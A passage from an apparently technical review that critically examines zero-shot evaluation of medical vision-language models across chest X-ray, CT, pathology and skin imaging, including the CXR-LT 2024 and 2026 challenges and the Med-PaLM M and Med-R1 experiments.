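Newer models trained on reports score higher. *SCCL-DT* (2026) reports an AUROC of about 0.92 on CheXpert and a mean of 0.850 over five collections of chest X-rays. But a high score on CheXpert does not guarantee a high score elsewhere. *SentZero* (2026) points out that CheXpert's test set is small and that the model that scored best on it was not the best on larger collections. In the same comparison, MedKLIP had an AUROC of 0.879 on CheXpert and 0.629 on PadChest.

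### The stress test of August 2026

In the supplement to *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?*, Bouaziz, Chebouba and Himeur (2026) measured a much lower score for CheXzero. Its mean AUROC on five CheXpert findings was 0.56, barely above chance. CXR-CLIP, a similar model, scored 0.58.

The study mainly examines how models perform on data from a new source, rather than on findings withheld from training. In one experiment, the researchers trained a small image network on NIH labels and tested it on CheXpert. Its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.88, and it did better when it had first learned from unlabelled chest X-rays instead of everyday photographs. They also trained models to match PadChest images with text, then had them pick out each image's own text from 6,800 entries in OpenI, another public collection. The right entry was among the top ten for about 0.2% of images,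 against 0.15% by chance. This test is very strict, since an identical sentence from another patient counts as a mistake. A simple classifier could partly recover which folder of OpenI an image came from using only the model's embedding, so the embeddings carry information about the source as well as the patient.

Bouaziz and colleagues warn that they include the CheXzero score only for context, not as evidence for their conclusions. The comparison isn't controlled because the models differ in architecture and training data. Still, the same model's fall from 0.889 to 0.56 on the same collection needs an explanation.

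The labels are one possibility. Bouaziz and colleagues counted CheXpert's "uncertain" labels as negative. Those labels come from software that reads reports, which suggests that they did not use the 500 test images that radiologists had labelled. To see how much damage wrong labels can do, let $a$ be the share of labelled positives that really show a finding, and $b$ the share of labelled negatives that do. If the errors are unrelated to the model's scores, a true AUROC of $A$ becomes

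$$A_{\text{measured}} = \tfrac{1}{2} + (a-b)\left(A-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

Label noise alone would lower CheXzero's score from 0.889 to 0.56 only if $a-b$ were about 0.15, which would mean the labels were almost unrelated to the images. Fytas and colleagues found a lot of disagreement between reports and images, but their figures correspond to an $a$ of roughly 0.6 and a $b$ of roughly 0.07, which would reduce the score to about 0.71. Noisy labels could therefore account for half of the fall, but probably not all of it.

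The two studies also prepared the images differently. Tiu and colleagues padded the X-rays to keep their proportions and adjusted the brightness with statistics from the training set. Bouaziz and colleagues stretched each X-ray to a square and used the same general-purpose settings for every collection. A model can lose accuracy if its input looks different from its training data. The wording of the prompts could also matter, but the supplement does not give it.

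There may also have been a fault in the testing software. In a supplementary table, 13 ordinary image networks all have mean AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.52 on CheXpert. One is a ResNet-18, the type of network that scored at least 0.82 in the main experiment. Networks that have learned anything should not all score at chance, but they could if the labels were attached to the wrong images or if the networks' final layer had not been trained. It is unclear whether the CheXzero test shared any steps with this one, but CXR-CLIP's score of 0.58 is also suspicious, because some public versions of that model had CheXpert in their training data.

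GLoRIA, an earlier image-text model, has also scored very differently between testers. Tiu and colleagues ran it on CheXpert and got an AUROC of 0.534, while *SentZero* lists it at 0.750. The score of 0.56 is therefore weak evidence against CheXzero, since a zero-shot score depends on the test procedure as well as the model. Running CheXzero on the original 500 images with the original preparation, then changing one thing at a time, would show why its scores differ.

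### The 2024 competition

The CXR-LT competition included a zero-shot task in 2024. Entrants received 258,871 training images from MIMIC-CXR with labels for 40 findings. The organisers withheld the labels for five others: bulla, cardiomyopathy (disease of the heart muscle), hilum (an abnormality at the root of the lung), osteopenia (reduced bone density) and scoliosis. The test set had 78,946 images from randomly selected patients, with labels that software extracted from the radiology reports.

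Lin and colleagues give these results for the top three teams. The last five rows are average precision for each finding.

| | 1st: University of Pennsylvania | 2nd: Xiamen University | 3rd: Pontifical Catholic University of Chile |
|---|---|---|---|
| mAP | 0.129 | 0.116 | 0.110 |
| Mean AUROC | 0.741 | 0.673 | 0.744 |
| Mean F1 | 0.075 | 0.035 | 0.094 |
| Hilum | 0.359 | 0.389 | 0.252 |
| Scoliosis | 0.205 | 0.158 | 0.036 |
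| Cardiomyopathy | 0.036 | 0.007 | 0.065 |
| Osteopenia | 0.034 | 0.037 | 0.036 |
| Bulla | 0.013 | 0.011 | 0.038 |

The third team's five values average 0.085 instead of 0.110, so at least one of them is probably a misprint. The most likely misprint is its scoliosis score, which is identical to its osteopenia score.

The winning system was only partly zero-shot. It combined an image-text model that used ChatGPT-written descriptions of the findings with a few-shot image model trained on examples of the withheld findings, which the team had mined from the reports. Lin and colleagues do not score the two models separately, so the contribution of the mined examples is unknown.

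The Chilean team ignored the supplied labels and used GPT-4 to extract new ones from the reports. It trained its model to judge whether short factual statements were true of an image. If any of those statements mentioned scoliosis or bullae, this model also saw examples of withheld findings during training. The Xiamen team came closest to a real zero-shot test. It trained its network from scratch and used GPT-4 to expand the names of the findings into descriptions. The network's AUROC was about 0.07 lower than those of the other two teams' models.

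More than half of the winner's mAP of 0.129 comes from hilum; the average over the other four findings is 0.072. In the competition's main task, the best systems averaged 0.136 on rare findings that they had labels for. The 0.129 and 0.136 cover different findings with different frequencies, so their similarity doesn't show that labels made little difference.

Training labels did not guarantee good results either. None of the top four systems in the main task had an average precision above 0.011 for infarction (tissue death from a blocked blood supply), even with training labels. Average precision for scoliosis reached 0.205 without training labels, although the winner may have had mined examples of it. Unlike an infarction, a curved spine is easy to see on a frontal X-ray, so zero-shot scores depend partly on how visible the chosen findings are.

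### The 2026 competition

For the 2026 edition, the organisers supplied 142,928 training images from PadChest with labels for 30 findings and withheld six: adenopathy (enlarged lymph nodes), bulla, goitre (an enlarged thyroid gland), infarction, osteopenia and scoliosis.

The rules were stricter this time. According to the organisers' full account, *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge*, entrants could not do supervised training on images with the six target labels, or start from a model trained that way. They could still use outside data, written prompts and image-text models trained on reports. A model could therefore have been trained on MIMIC-CXR reports that mentioned scoliosis, paired with X-rays that showed it, without using the scoliosis label.

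Radiologists checked the labels of all the test images. The internal test set has 305 images from PadChest. The external set has 79 images from the NIH collection and tests whether a model still works on images from another hospital. To build the external set, two radiologists reviewed 159 candidates. They agreed that 30 showed at least one of the six findings and disagreed about 53, of which a third radiologist confirmed 49. So in more than half of the external images, one of the first two radiologists had not seen any of the six findings.

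Dong, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the CXR-LT 2026 Challenge*, list seven teams:

| Team, from first place to last | F1 | AUROC | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVMAIL × MIHL | 0.1183 | 0.8073 | 0.4315 |
| Cool Peace | 0.2025 | 0.6705 | 0.3106 |
| zuang | 0.1742 | 0.5903 | 0.2235 |
| 2025110451 | 0.0000 | 0.5275 | 0.1799 |
| laghaei, uccaeid and mshamani (tied) | 0.2303 | 0.5032 | 0.1686 |

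### Why the two years' scores are not comparable

The best mAP rose from 0.129 to 0.4315 between the two competitions. This looks like a threefold improvement, but much of it could come from the choice of test images. In 2026 the organisers only used images with at least one of the six withheld findings. If $p_1, \dots, p_6$ are the shares of images with each finding, their sum is the average number of withheld findings per image, which is at least 1. So

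$$\frac{p_1+p_2+\dots+p_6}{6} \geq \frac{1}{6} \approx 0.167$$

Ranking the images at random would give an mAP about equal to this average share. The three tied teams' results confirm this, with a near-random AUROC of 0.5032 and an mAP of 0.1686.

In 2024 the test images came from ordinary patients, and most of the withheld findings were rare. The Xiamen team's average precision was 0.007 for cardiomyopathy and 0.011 for bulla, which suggests that each appeared in about 1% of images or fewer. Chance level for those findings was therefore far below 1/6.

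AUROC does not depend on prevalence, and it rose much less, from 0.744 for the best of the 2024 top three to 0.8073. But these two values measure different things. In 2024 a model had to rank patients with scoliosis above everyone else, including healthy people, whereas in 2026 it had to rank them above patients with one of the other five findings, because the test set included no one else. The 2026 scores therefore do not measure how often the winning model would wrongly flag a healthy person.

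The withheld findings also changed. Only bulla, osteopenia and scoliosis remain from the 2024 list, although Dong and colleagues write that they kept all five findings and added goitre. Adenopathy and infarction, which were among the 40 findings that entrants had labels for in 2024, replaced cardiomyopathy and hilum. Losing hilum alone would make the averages hard to compare, because it supplied so much of the 2024 winner's score.

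The same problem affects comparisons within 2026. Dong and colleagues conclude that large-scale image-text training "significantly mitigates the performance drop typically associated with zero-shot diagnosis". The winning team's mAP was 0.5854 on the 30 trained findings and 0.4315 on the six withheld ones, but these scores understate the gap. Teams at chance on the trained findings scored about 0.058, so the winner scored about ten times chance on those findings and only about two and a half times chance on the withheld ones. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.926 to 0.807. The winner still clearly learned something about findings without labels.

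The small number of cases adds to the uncertainty. The two test sets together have 384 images for six findings. When the organisers resampled the images to estimate confidence intervals, they had to allow for samples with no cases of a finding.

### Why the winner's F1 was below chance

The winner ranked the images far better than any other team, but its F1 of 0.1183 was about half that of the three teams whose rankings were at chance level. As in 2024, the organisers calculated F1 with a fixed threshold of 0.5.

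A team can get a respectable F1 on this test with no skill by flagging every finding on every image. If each finding were present in a sixth of the images, this would give an F1 of 2/7 (0.286). The average is lower if some findings are more common than others. The tied teams' score of 0.2303 is about what this strategy would give. Their three scores are identical to four decimal places, so they probably all submitted the same near-constant predictions.

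The winning team describes its own method in *Handling Supervision Scarcity in Chest X-Ray Classification* (2026). For each finding it wrote several short descriptions and averaged their cosine similarities to the image. It then turned the average similarity $\bar{s}$ into a score:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-5\bar{s}}}$$

This score is above 0.5 whenever $\bar{s}$ is above zero. But zero has no special meaning, because contrastive training only compares similarities with each other, and adding the same amount to all of them would not change the loss. The similarities for one finding might run from 0.02 to 0.15, so that the model flags every image, while those for another run from −0.12 to −0.01, so that it flags none. The ranking could be excellent in both cases. A finding that the model never flags has an F1 of zero, and a few of these would pull the average below that of flagging everything.

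CheXzero's method is less prone to this problem because it compares each positive prompt with a negative one, which cancels some of the offset. The winning team left out the negative prompts. The organisers ranked entries by mAP alone, so the team had no reason to worry about the threshold. The formula may not fully explain the result, though. The team's F1 on the development images was 0.259, so the team may have changed its prompts or scaling before the final test.

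### Choosing a model without labels for the target findings

Developers normally compare versions of a model on labelled validation images. In a zero-shot test, they should not have validation images labelled for the target findings, because those labels would influence which version they choose.

The winning team used WhyXrayCLIP, a model that other researchers had trained on images and reports from MIMIC-CXR, and ran it with fixed prompts. The team did no training on the competition's own data for this task. This left it little to choose, which avoids the problem almost entirely. During the development phase, though, the organisers scored predictions on 200 labelled images and showed entrants the results immediately. Across both tasks, 23 teams made 2,475 submissions. Entrants never saw the labels, but a team could try several sets of prompts and keep the one with the best score.

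The runners-up, led by researchers at the South Korean institute KAIST, wanted to train their model further and needed a way to tell whether this helped. Their paper, also titled *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge*, describes a substitute for the missing labels. They treated six of the 30 trained findings as unseen by removing all images with those findings from the training set, then trained on the other 24 and tested on the six. They did this for three groups of findings: structural abnormalities and devices, common diseases, and rare or critical conditions.

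CheXzero, the starting point, had an average mAP of 0.319 over the three groups before further training. Ordinary fine-tuning raised it to 0.322, and adding a second loss that gives more weight to the rare positive examples raised it to 0.339. Almost all of this gain came from the first two groups. For rare or critical conditions, which seem the most like the real targets, the score rose only from 0.313 to 0.315.

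This check works only to the extent that the substitutes resemble the real targets. Reports mention common diseases far more often than goitre, so CheXzero had probably learned much more about some of the substitutes than about the findings in the final test. On that test, the KAIST team's model scored 0.3106 and the winner's scored 0.4315. The winner's model had a larger image encoder and different training, so the comparison cannot show whether the KAIST team's extra training helped. Testing that would require running the original CheXzero on the same 384 images.

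## Zero-shot recognition in CT, pathology and skin images

Chest X-rays suit zero-shot testing unusually well because they are flat images and hospitals have released hundreds of thousands of them with reports. A CT scan has hundreds of slices, a scanned microscope slide can have billions of pixels, and a skin photograph often has no report. Developers have applied contrastive classification to all three, and the results vary widely.

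### Eighteen abnormalities in one CT scan

Hamamci and colleagues trained CT-CLIP on CT-RATE, their collection of 25,692 chest CT scans from a hospital in Istanbul, each with its radiologist's report. They convert every scan to a block of 480 × 480 × 240 voxels (three-dimensional pixels), which the image encoder divides into 13,824 cubes with sides of 15 mm. The encoder condenses them into one embedding of 512 numbers. To test for 18 abnormalities, the researchers compare this embedding with 18 pairs of positive and negative prompts, as CheXzero does for X-rays, so testing for another abnormality requires only one more pair.

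For comparison, they trained a supervised model, CT-Net, on the same collection with labels that software had extracted from the reports. CT-CLIP's mean AUROC was 0.102 higher than CT-Net's on CT-RATE patients held back for testing. It was 0.085 higher on RAD-ChestCT, a collection from the United States, and 0.087 higher on 1,024 scans from the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center. *Sparse Concept Channels in Frozen 3D CT Vision Encoders* (2026) lists CT-CLIP's absolute scores for two of these tests, from which CT-Net's follow by subtraction:

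| Test data | CT-Net, trained on labels | CT-CLIP, zero-shot | CT-CLIP after fine-tuning on labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CT-RATE (1,564 scans) | 0.629 | 0.731 | 0.756 |
| RAD-ChestCT (3,630 scans) | 0.544 | 0.629 | 0.650 |

CT-Net is a weak baseline, since its score on RAD-ChestCT is close to chance. Other supervised models can do much better. In *Comprehensive language-image pre-training for 3D medical image understanding*, Wald, Hamamci and colleagues (2025) trained a small classifier on top of an image encoder that had learned from CT scans without any text. Its AUROC was 0.83 on CT-RATE and 0.71 on RAD-ChestCT. Hamamci and colleagues conclude that explicit labels are unnecessary for high performance when reports are available, but their comparison with CT-Net shows only that CT-CLIP, trained without labels, beats one weak model trained with them.

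The researchers also describe zero-shot classification as the ability to categorise "previously unseen classes". They suggest that a model familiar with consolidation, nodules and reticulation (a net-like pattern in the lung) might identify a rare lung disease from a combination of these features, but they did not test this. All 18 abnormalities come from the CT-RATE reports. The researchers annotated 1,000 of those reports by hand and trained a text classifier to label the rest. CT-CLIP was trained without these labels, but on reports from the same collection, so its training data presumably included scans showing a hiatal hernia (part of the stomach that has slipped up into the chest) paired with reports that named it.

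The fine-tuned version in the last column raises the same problem. Hamamci and colleagues argue that it can recognise abnormalities outside its fine-tuning, but they fine-tuned and tested it on the same 18 abnormalities. To test the stronger claim on hiatal hernia, they would have to retrain the model without the reports that mention hiatal hernia and the matching scans.

### Long reports and short prompts

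CT reports are long; the findings section of a CT-RATE report averages 243 tokens, while a prompt may have three or four words. A text encoder that has only processed whole reports may embed such a short phrase poorly, and it may give "effusion present" and "no effusion present" nearly the same embedding.

Wald and colleagues address this in their model COLIPRI with an additional training loss, the Opposite Sentence Loss. It works as follows:

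1. A language model splits each report into eight sections, shortens the sentences and marks each as describing something abnormal or something normal.
2. The training program picks an abnormal sentence from the scan's own report, such as "pleural effusion", and creates its opposite by putting "No" in front. The pair gets the label $y=1$ because the original sentence is true of the scan.
3. If a section of the report has no abnormal sentences, the program borrows one from the same section of another patient's report. This pair gets the label $y=0$.
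4. The model computes $p$, the probability of the positive sentence, with the softmax over two similarities that zero-shot tests use. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{OSL}} = -y\log p-(1-y)\log(1-p)$$

The total contrastive loss gives equal weight to this term and the usual matching of scans with reports. COLIPRI is therefore trained on the same task that the zero-shot test requires.

To measure the effect, Wald and colleagues compared short prompts with the averaged report embeddings that Khlaut and colleagues also tried. On validation scans, the AUROCs were:

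| | Averaged reports | Short prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Without the additional loss | 0.805 | 0.741 |
| With the additional loss | 0.819 | 0.817 |

Prompt wording alone lowered the first version's score by 0.064, and the additional loss removed almost all of that gap. This is useful in practice because short prompts don't require sorted reports. However, the loss also makes COLIPRI less of a zero-shot model than CT-CLIP, because the values of $y$ are effectively labels. A language model extracts them from reports, much as Hamamci and colleagues' classifier did for CT-Net, but they cover whatever the reports mention instead of a fixed list.

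Other CT models are sensitive to wording as well as length. *CA-GCL* (2026) compares five common phrasings with a set of unusual ones. With the unusual phrasings, CT-CLIP's AUROC on CT-RATE fell from 0.719 to 0.694. A newer model, fVLM, fell from about 0.76 to 0.677, losing its lead over CT-CLIP.

Labels improve classification even when the prompts are good. COLIPRI's final version had an AUROC of 0.80 on CT-RATE without labels and 0.86 with a classifier trained on its embeddings, although the 0.80 average leaves out two of the 18 abnormalities. *Sparse Concept Channels* reports a larger gap for another CT model, Pillar-0, which scored 0.682 without labels and 0.833 with them. Both tests used the same image encoder, so its embeddings contained information that the prompts did not retrieve. Part of the gap may be due to the prompts, which used the template Hamamci and colleagues chose for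 CT-CLIP.

### Common and rare tumours

Pathologists classify tumours by examining thin slices of tissue under a microscope. A digital slide is too large for an image encoder to process at once, so the usual method is to cut it into thousands of tiles, have the model assign each tile to the tumour type whose name fits best, and combine the results into a diagnosis for the slide.

He, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Pathology Foundation Models via Few-shot Prompt-tuning for Rare Cancer Subtyping*, tested four contrastive models this way, on common and rare cancers separately. They report balanced accuracy, which is the share of correct answers within each class, averaged over the $C$ classes:

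$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C}\frac{\text{correct answers in class } i}{\text{slides in class } i}$$

The score weights rare and common classes equally, so a model that always gives the same answer scores $1/C$, where $C$ is the number of classes. The table shows zero-shot results for KEEP, the strongest of the four models overall. The last column is for PathPT, the researchers' own method, which trains on up to ten labelled slides per subtype and leaves the image encoder unchanged. This column shows PathPT with KEEP for the rare tumours and with whichever of the four models gave the best result for the common ones.

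| Tumours | Subtypes | Chance | Zero-shot | With labelled slides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Common* | | | | |
| Ovarian cancer | 5 | 0.20 | 0.660 | 0.820 |
| Brain and breast cancer (mean of two tests) | 3 and 2 | 0.42 | 0.685 | 0.769 |
| *Rare, adults* | | | | |
| Brain tumours | 30 | 0.03 | 0.408 | 0.679 |
| Sarcoma | 5 | 0.20 | 0.451 | 0.682 |
| Thymoma | 4 | 0.25 | 0.291 | 0.745 |
| Uterine carcinosarcoma | 2 | 0.50 | 0.510 | 0.693 |
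| *Rare, children* | | | | |
| Nephroblastoma (kidney) | 5 | 0.20 | 0.265 | 0.491 |
| Hepatoblastoma (liver) | 4 | 0.25 | 0.313 | 0.524 |

Zero-shot recognition worked fairly well for the common cancers and barely at all for several rare ones. On nephroblastoma, none of the four models scored above 0.28. Rarity does not fully explain the difference, because KEEP did far better than chance on 30 types of brain tumour, many of them rare, but no better than chance on two types of uterine carcinosarcoma.

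The difference may arise because the brain tumours include quite different diseases, while the nephroblastoma subtypes are mostly different mixtures of the same three tissues. A single tile may show only one of those tissues, so a method that classifies tiles separately is poorly suited to recognising a mixture. Similarly, the uterine subtypes differ in whether the tumour contains tissue foreign to the uterus, such as cartilage, which may occupy only a small part of the slide.

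The thymoma result is the most informative. A few labelled slides raised the balanced accuracy from 0.291 to 0.745 without any change to the image encoder. KEEP's embeddings must therefore already have separated the four types reasonably well, but the model could not connect them to the names "type A", "type AB", "type B1" and "type B2". Unlike "enlarged heart", these names do not describe what the image shows.

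Some of the childhood results rest on very few slides. He et al. had only 12 slides of one nephroblastoma subtype and tested on about half of them, so each test slide changes the balanced accuracy by about 0.03. This uncertainty is large compared with the differences between models, but it does not change the conclusion that they all performed close to chance.

### What multiple-choice questions measure

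Generative models are usually tested differently. *PathVLM-Eval* (Gilal, Zegour and colleagues, 2025) evaluated more than 60 openly available models on PathMMU, a collection of multiple-choice questions about pathology images. The best model, Qwen2-VL-72B-Instruct, averaged 64.0%, compared with a score of 71.8% that the paper cites for human pathologists on the same benchmark. Qwen2-VL is a general-purpose model, so its result doesn't show whether medical training helps.

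A multiple-choice score measures whether a model can pick the right answer from a short list, which is easier than naming a disease unprompted. If every question has four options and a model guesses at random whenever it cannot identify the answer, a score of 64% means that it identified the answer to 52% of the questions. A model can also rule out wrong options or infer the answer from the wording. When Gilal and colleagues blacked out the images, Qwen2-VL still answered many questions correctly, though fewer than before.

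Their choice of questions moves the test further from recognition. They used three of PathMMU's five parts, taken from research articles, social media and teaching material. They left out a part made up of classification tasks, which would have been the closest equivalent to He and colleagues' test, because the data were difficult to obtain. Chanda, Aryal and colleagues (2026) report in *A new era in computational pathology* that the social media and teaching parts come from OpenPath and Quilt-1M, which developers also use to train pathology models. A pathology model tested on those parts may therefore have been trained on the same images.

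The scores also depend on the testing software. One version of LLaVA, another general-purpose model, answered about 6% of the questions correctly under one program and 37% under another. Random guessing would give about 25%, so the lower score is probably due to the software failing to read the model's answers rather than to a lack of knowledge.

### Naming the features of a skin lesion first

Dermatologists often judge a mole by its colours, border, symmetry and pattern. Patrício, Teixeira and Neves (2025) imitate this with two models in *A two-step concept-based approach for enhanced interpretability and trust*. A contrastive model compares the image with descriptions of such features and lists those that score above a threshold. A language model then receives the list, without the image, and chooses between melanoma and nevus (a harmless mole). A doctor can read and correct the list before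 the second step.

The study's 2024 preprint, *A Two-Step Concept-Based Approach for Enhanced Interpretability and Trust*, gives results for three public collections of dermoscopic images (magnified photographs of the skin). The table shows balanced accuracy in per cent on PH², Derm7pt and HAM10000, in that order, where chance is 50%. Mistral and MMed-Llama are the language models, and "direct" means comparing the image with the words "nevus" and "melanoma" in one step.

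| Image model | Two steps, Mistral | Two steps, MMed-Llama | Direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (general) | 53 / 54 / 55 | 46 / 37 / 45 | 50 / 50 / 48 |
| BiomedCLIP (biomedical) | 49 / 44 / 44 | 55 / 46 / 46 | 57 / 66 / 57 |
| MONET (skin) | 67 / 68 / 54 | 64 / 61 / 61 | 83 / 72 / 65 |
| ExpLICD (skin) | 77 / 79 / 76 | 78 / 79 / 76 | 47 / 54 / 55 |

Patrício and colleagues conclude that naming the features first improves performance. It did for ExpLICD, but MONET and BiomedCLIP did better with the direct method on all three collections. ExpLICD's developers had fine-tuned it on a fixed set of skin features, which prepared it well for the first step but poorly for the direct comparison. Its 76–79% therefore comes from a specialised model, even though the two-step method itself requires no training.

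Mistakes in the first step explain many of the errors. When the researchers replaced MONET's features with the correct ones, MMed-Llama's balanced accuracy on HAM10000 rose from 61% to 80%. Mistral's rose only from 53.5% to 58%, so it often gave the wrong diagnosis even with the correct features.

Patrício and colleagues also observe that CLIP and BiomedCLIP frequently classify lesions as benign. Combined with Mistral, CLIP had a melanoma sensitivity of 8% on PH², 20% on Derm7pt and 11% on HAM10000. On Derm7pt it missed 81 of 101 melanomas. Its plain accuracy there was still 67% because most of the lesions are benign, but always answering "nevus" would have given 68%.

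However, this tendency also depends on the language model. With MMed-Llama in place of Mistral, CLIP had 87% sensitivity and 2% specificity on HAM10000, so it called nearly everything melanoma. CLIP did the same in the direct test. Its features apparently carry so little information about these lesions that the answer depends mostly on the language model or the wording of the prompt. Either bias would make the system useless in a clinic, and both show up as a balanced accuracy near 50%.

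Newer skin models are much stronger. Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained *DermFM-Zero*, a contrastive model, first on three million unlabelled skin images and then on a million image-text pairs. Without task-specific training, it had a balanced accuracy of 0.744 on HAM10000, where it chose among several kinds of lesion instead of two. On collections with 128 and 134 skin conditions it scored 0.498 and 0.452, where chance is below 0.01. In a comparison with 1,090 clinicians on skin cancer images, its accuracy was 71.7%, against 69.4% for the dermatologists among them. Clinicians with more than ten years of experience were about two percentage points more accurate than the model.

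DermFM-Zero also scored 0.893 on DAFFODIL-5, a set of rare diseases that includes Stevens-Johnson syndrome, a life-threatening skin reaction. The dataset's name suggests it has only five classes, and choosing among five is much easier than choosing among 134, so this score does not show that the model recognises rare diseases better than common ones.

### Why the results differ

In most of these studies, the training text probably included the names of the tested conditions. This is nearly certain for CT-CLIP. For skin, *Derm1M* describes a collection of about a million image-text pairs covering more than 390 conditions. Yan and colleagues tested DermFM-Zero on that collection's validation set, so they may well have trained the model on the rest.

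*Generating dermatopathology reports from gigapixel whole slide images with HistoGPT* reports a particularly clear case in pathology. HistoGPT, a model that writes reports on skin biopsies, was trained with labels for basal cell carcinoma but not for its subtypes, which appeared only in the free text of the training reports. It still distinguished three subtypes on slides from another hospital with a weighted F1 of 0.63. None of the studies removed a condition's name from the training text, so even their best results show that a model can learn a condition without labels, but not that it can recognise a new concept.

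Zero-shot recognition can be poor even for familiar terms if the visual difference is small. Radiologists often mention lung nodules, but *NV-Reason-CT* (2026) reports a zero-shot AUROC of only 0.57 for CT-CLIP on nodules, compared with 0.86 on an enlarged heart. A 5 mm nodule fills about 2% of one of the 13,824 cubes into which CT-CLIP divides a scan, and a single embedding may retain little of it. COLIPRI reached 0.71 for nodules in the same comparison, so better models can recover some of this detail.

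The size of a finding does not fully explain the scores, since CT-CLIP scored 0.85 for coronary artery calcium, which is also small. Calcium is very bright on CT and becomes more common with age, so the model may partly be estimating the patient's age.

Both zero-shot and supervised CT models scored lower when tested on scans from another hospital. CT-CLIP's score fell by 0.10 between CT-RATE and RAD-ChestCT, and that of Wald and colleagues' classifier, which was trained with labels on an encoder trained without text, fell by 0.12. Differences in the scans and label definitions could affect both. *EXACT* (2026) reports a smaller fall for CT-CLIP, to 0.689, on 505 scans from Mianyang, China.

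The childhood tumours are the best external test in pathology because the slides come from a private hospital collection. Zero-shot scores on them were close to chance. But classifying these tumours also requires the finest distinctions, so the low scores could reflect the new hospital, the harder task or both.

Most of the skin results come from public collections, which may make the models look better than they are. *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Clinical Dermatology?* (2026) compares generative models on public benchmarks and on real hospital consultations, with photographs from emergency departments and general practices. On the benchmarks, the best open model had the right diagnosis among its first three suggestions in 27% of cases, and GPT-4.1 in 42%. The study concludes that even these figures substantially overestimate how well the models do in the clinic. The models' diagnoses also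 changed a great deal when the referring doctor's note was incomplete or wrong.

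## New tasks and new imaging types

In the tests described so far, a model names a finding or scores how well a name fits an image. Developers also report that their models can carry out tasks outside their training. A task is new in a sense if its input, question or output changes, but a model can often handle the change with a skill it already has. A model that can write reports needs no new skill to say whether the heart is enlarged, but it would need one to draw the heart's outline.

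Papers sometimes conflate these changes. *MEDIC-AD* (2026) claims "superior generalization to unseen medical imaging modalities and conditions" for a model that detects abnormalities. However, the test uses MRI, CT and X-ray images, and the only stated requirement is that the datasets were absent from training. A new set of brain MRI scans is not a new imaging type for a model trained on other MRI scans.

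The date of a test also matters, because a model cannot have been trained on a task created after its training ended. *EyeVQA* (2026), a set of questions about eye images, was published in September 2026, after training had ended for at least some of the fourteen models it covers, such as Qwen2.5-VL from early 2025. But new questions can use old images, and *EyeVQA* tests familiar skills, from recognising what an image shows to pointing out where it is.

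### Two X-rays instead of one

The smallest change from training was in one of the two new-task tests that Tu and colleagues ran on Med-PaLM M in 2023. They trained the model to write a report from a single chest X-ray, then tested it on two from the same examination, one frontal and one from the side (lateral). Only the pairing was new, because the researchers had used every image in an examination, whichever the view, as a separate training example with the same report.

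This training sometimes required the model to describe findings that were not visible in the image it was given. The text-only exemplar for report writing belongs to a lateral X-ray, but its report mentions a 2 mm spot that is visible only on the frontal X-ray. A second view could therefore make the task easier by supplying missing information.

The table shows some results for the 84-billion-parameter model. For the first three rows, software extracts the findings from the model's report and the radiologist's report and compares them. Micro-F1 pools the counts for all findings before calculating F1, while macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for the separate findings. The last two rows measure how well the reports agree in their clinical terms and in their wording.

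| Measure | One view | Two views |
|---|---|---|
| Micro-F1, 14 findings | 53.56% | 50.54% |
| Macro-F1, 14 findings | 39.83% | 37.78% |
| Micro-F1, 5 main findings | 57.88% | 56.37% |
| RadGraph F1 (clinical terms and their relations) | 26.71% | 28.30% |
| BLEU-1 (shared words) | 32.31% | 34.58% |

Tu and colleagues reasonably describe the two-view results as comparable to the single-view ones, but the two columns cover different sets of examinations, since only some examinations have both views. Patients with both views were probably healthier on average, because hospitals usually take a single X-ray at the bedside when a patient is too ill to stand. Healthier patients have fewer findings, which tends to lower F1, and their reports are mostly stock phrases, which are easier to match. This could explain why the scores for findings fell while those for wording rose, even if the second image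 had no effect.

The result therefore shows that a second image did not disrupt the model's output, but not that the model used the image. To test whether it did, a tester could run the same examinations with the frontal view alone, with both views, and with the frontal view paired with another patient's lateral view.

### Classification without classification training

The other test changes the output. Tu and colleagues trained a version of their 84-billion-parameter model without chest X-ray classification. On five conditions, its mean AUROC was lower than the full model's (73.88% against 78.35%), but its macro-F1 was higher (43.97% against 36.83%). They cite the higher macro-F1 as evidence of compelling zero-shot performance.

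As in the 2024 chest X-ray competition, the two measures can give different results because a model that ranks images well still has a low F1 if it flags too few of them. That may have happened here, since most answers in the classification training were "no", which could have made the full model answer "yes" too rarely. Of the full model's three sizes, the 84-billion-parameter one came second on AUROC but last on macro-F1, which also suggests that macro-F1 depends heavily on how readily a model answers "yes".

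The results suggest that learning to write reports teaches a model most of what it needs to classify these five conditions, but the higher macro-F1 does not show that the model classifies better without classification training. PaLM-E, the base model, had an AUROC of 51.48% on the same test, close to chance. Medical training without the classification task raised this by 22 points, and adding the task raised it by another 4 or 5. *CrossMed* (2025), a benchmark for medical image tasks, also reports that the benefits of related training data extend from one task to another.

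The format was also partly familiar to the model. It had learned to answer multiple-choice questions about skin lesions and mammograms, and two of its other training datasets, VQA-RAD and Slake-VQA, include yes-or-no questions and chest X-rays.

### Reinforcement learning on one imaging type

In *Med-R1*, Lai, Zhong and colleagues (2025) tested larger changes more systematically. They trained a separate copy of Qwen2-VL-2B, a general-purpose model with two billion parameters, on each of eight imaging types: CT, MRI, X-ray, ultrasound, microscopy, dermoscopy, fundus photography (photographs of the back of the eye) and optical coherence tomography (OCT), which uses light to make cross-sections of tissue such as the retina. They then tested every copy on all eight types.

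The questions come from the public part of OmniMedVQA, which has 88,996 multiple-choice questions about 82,059 images. Lai and colleagues used 80% of the questions for training and 20% for testing. The base model may already have been trained on some of the images.

In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce the answers it is given. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers and a program rewards the good ones. Lai and colleagues used a method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which works as follows:

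1. The model writes four responses to the same question, with some randomness so that they differ.
2. A program gives each response one point if it has the reasoning and the answer in the required places, and another if it chose the right letter.
3. The program compares each response's reward $r_i$ with the mean $\bar r$ and standard deviation $s$ of the four rewards:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i-\bar r}{s}$$

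4. Training makes responses with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. Two further terms limit the size of each update and keep the model close to the original.

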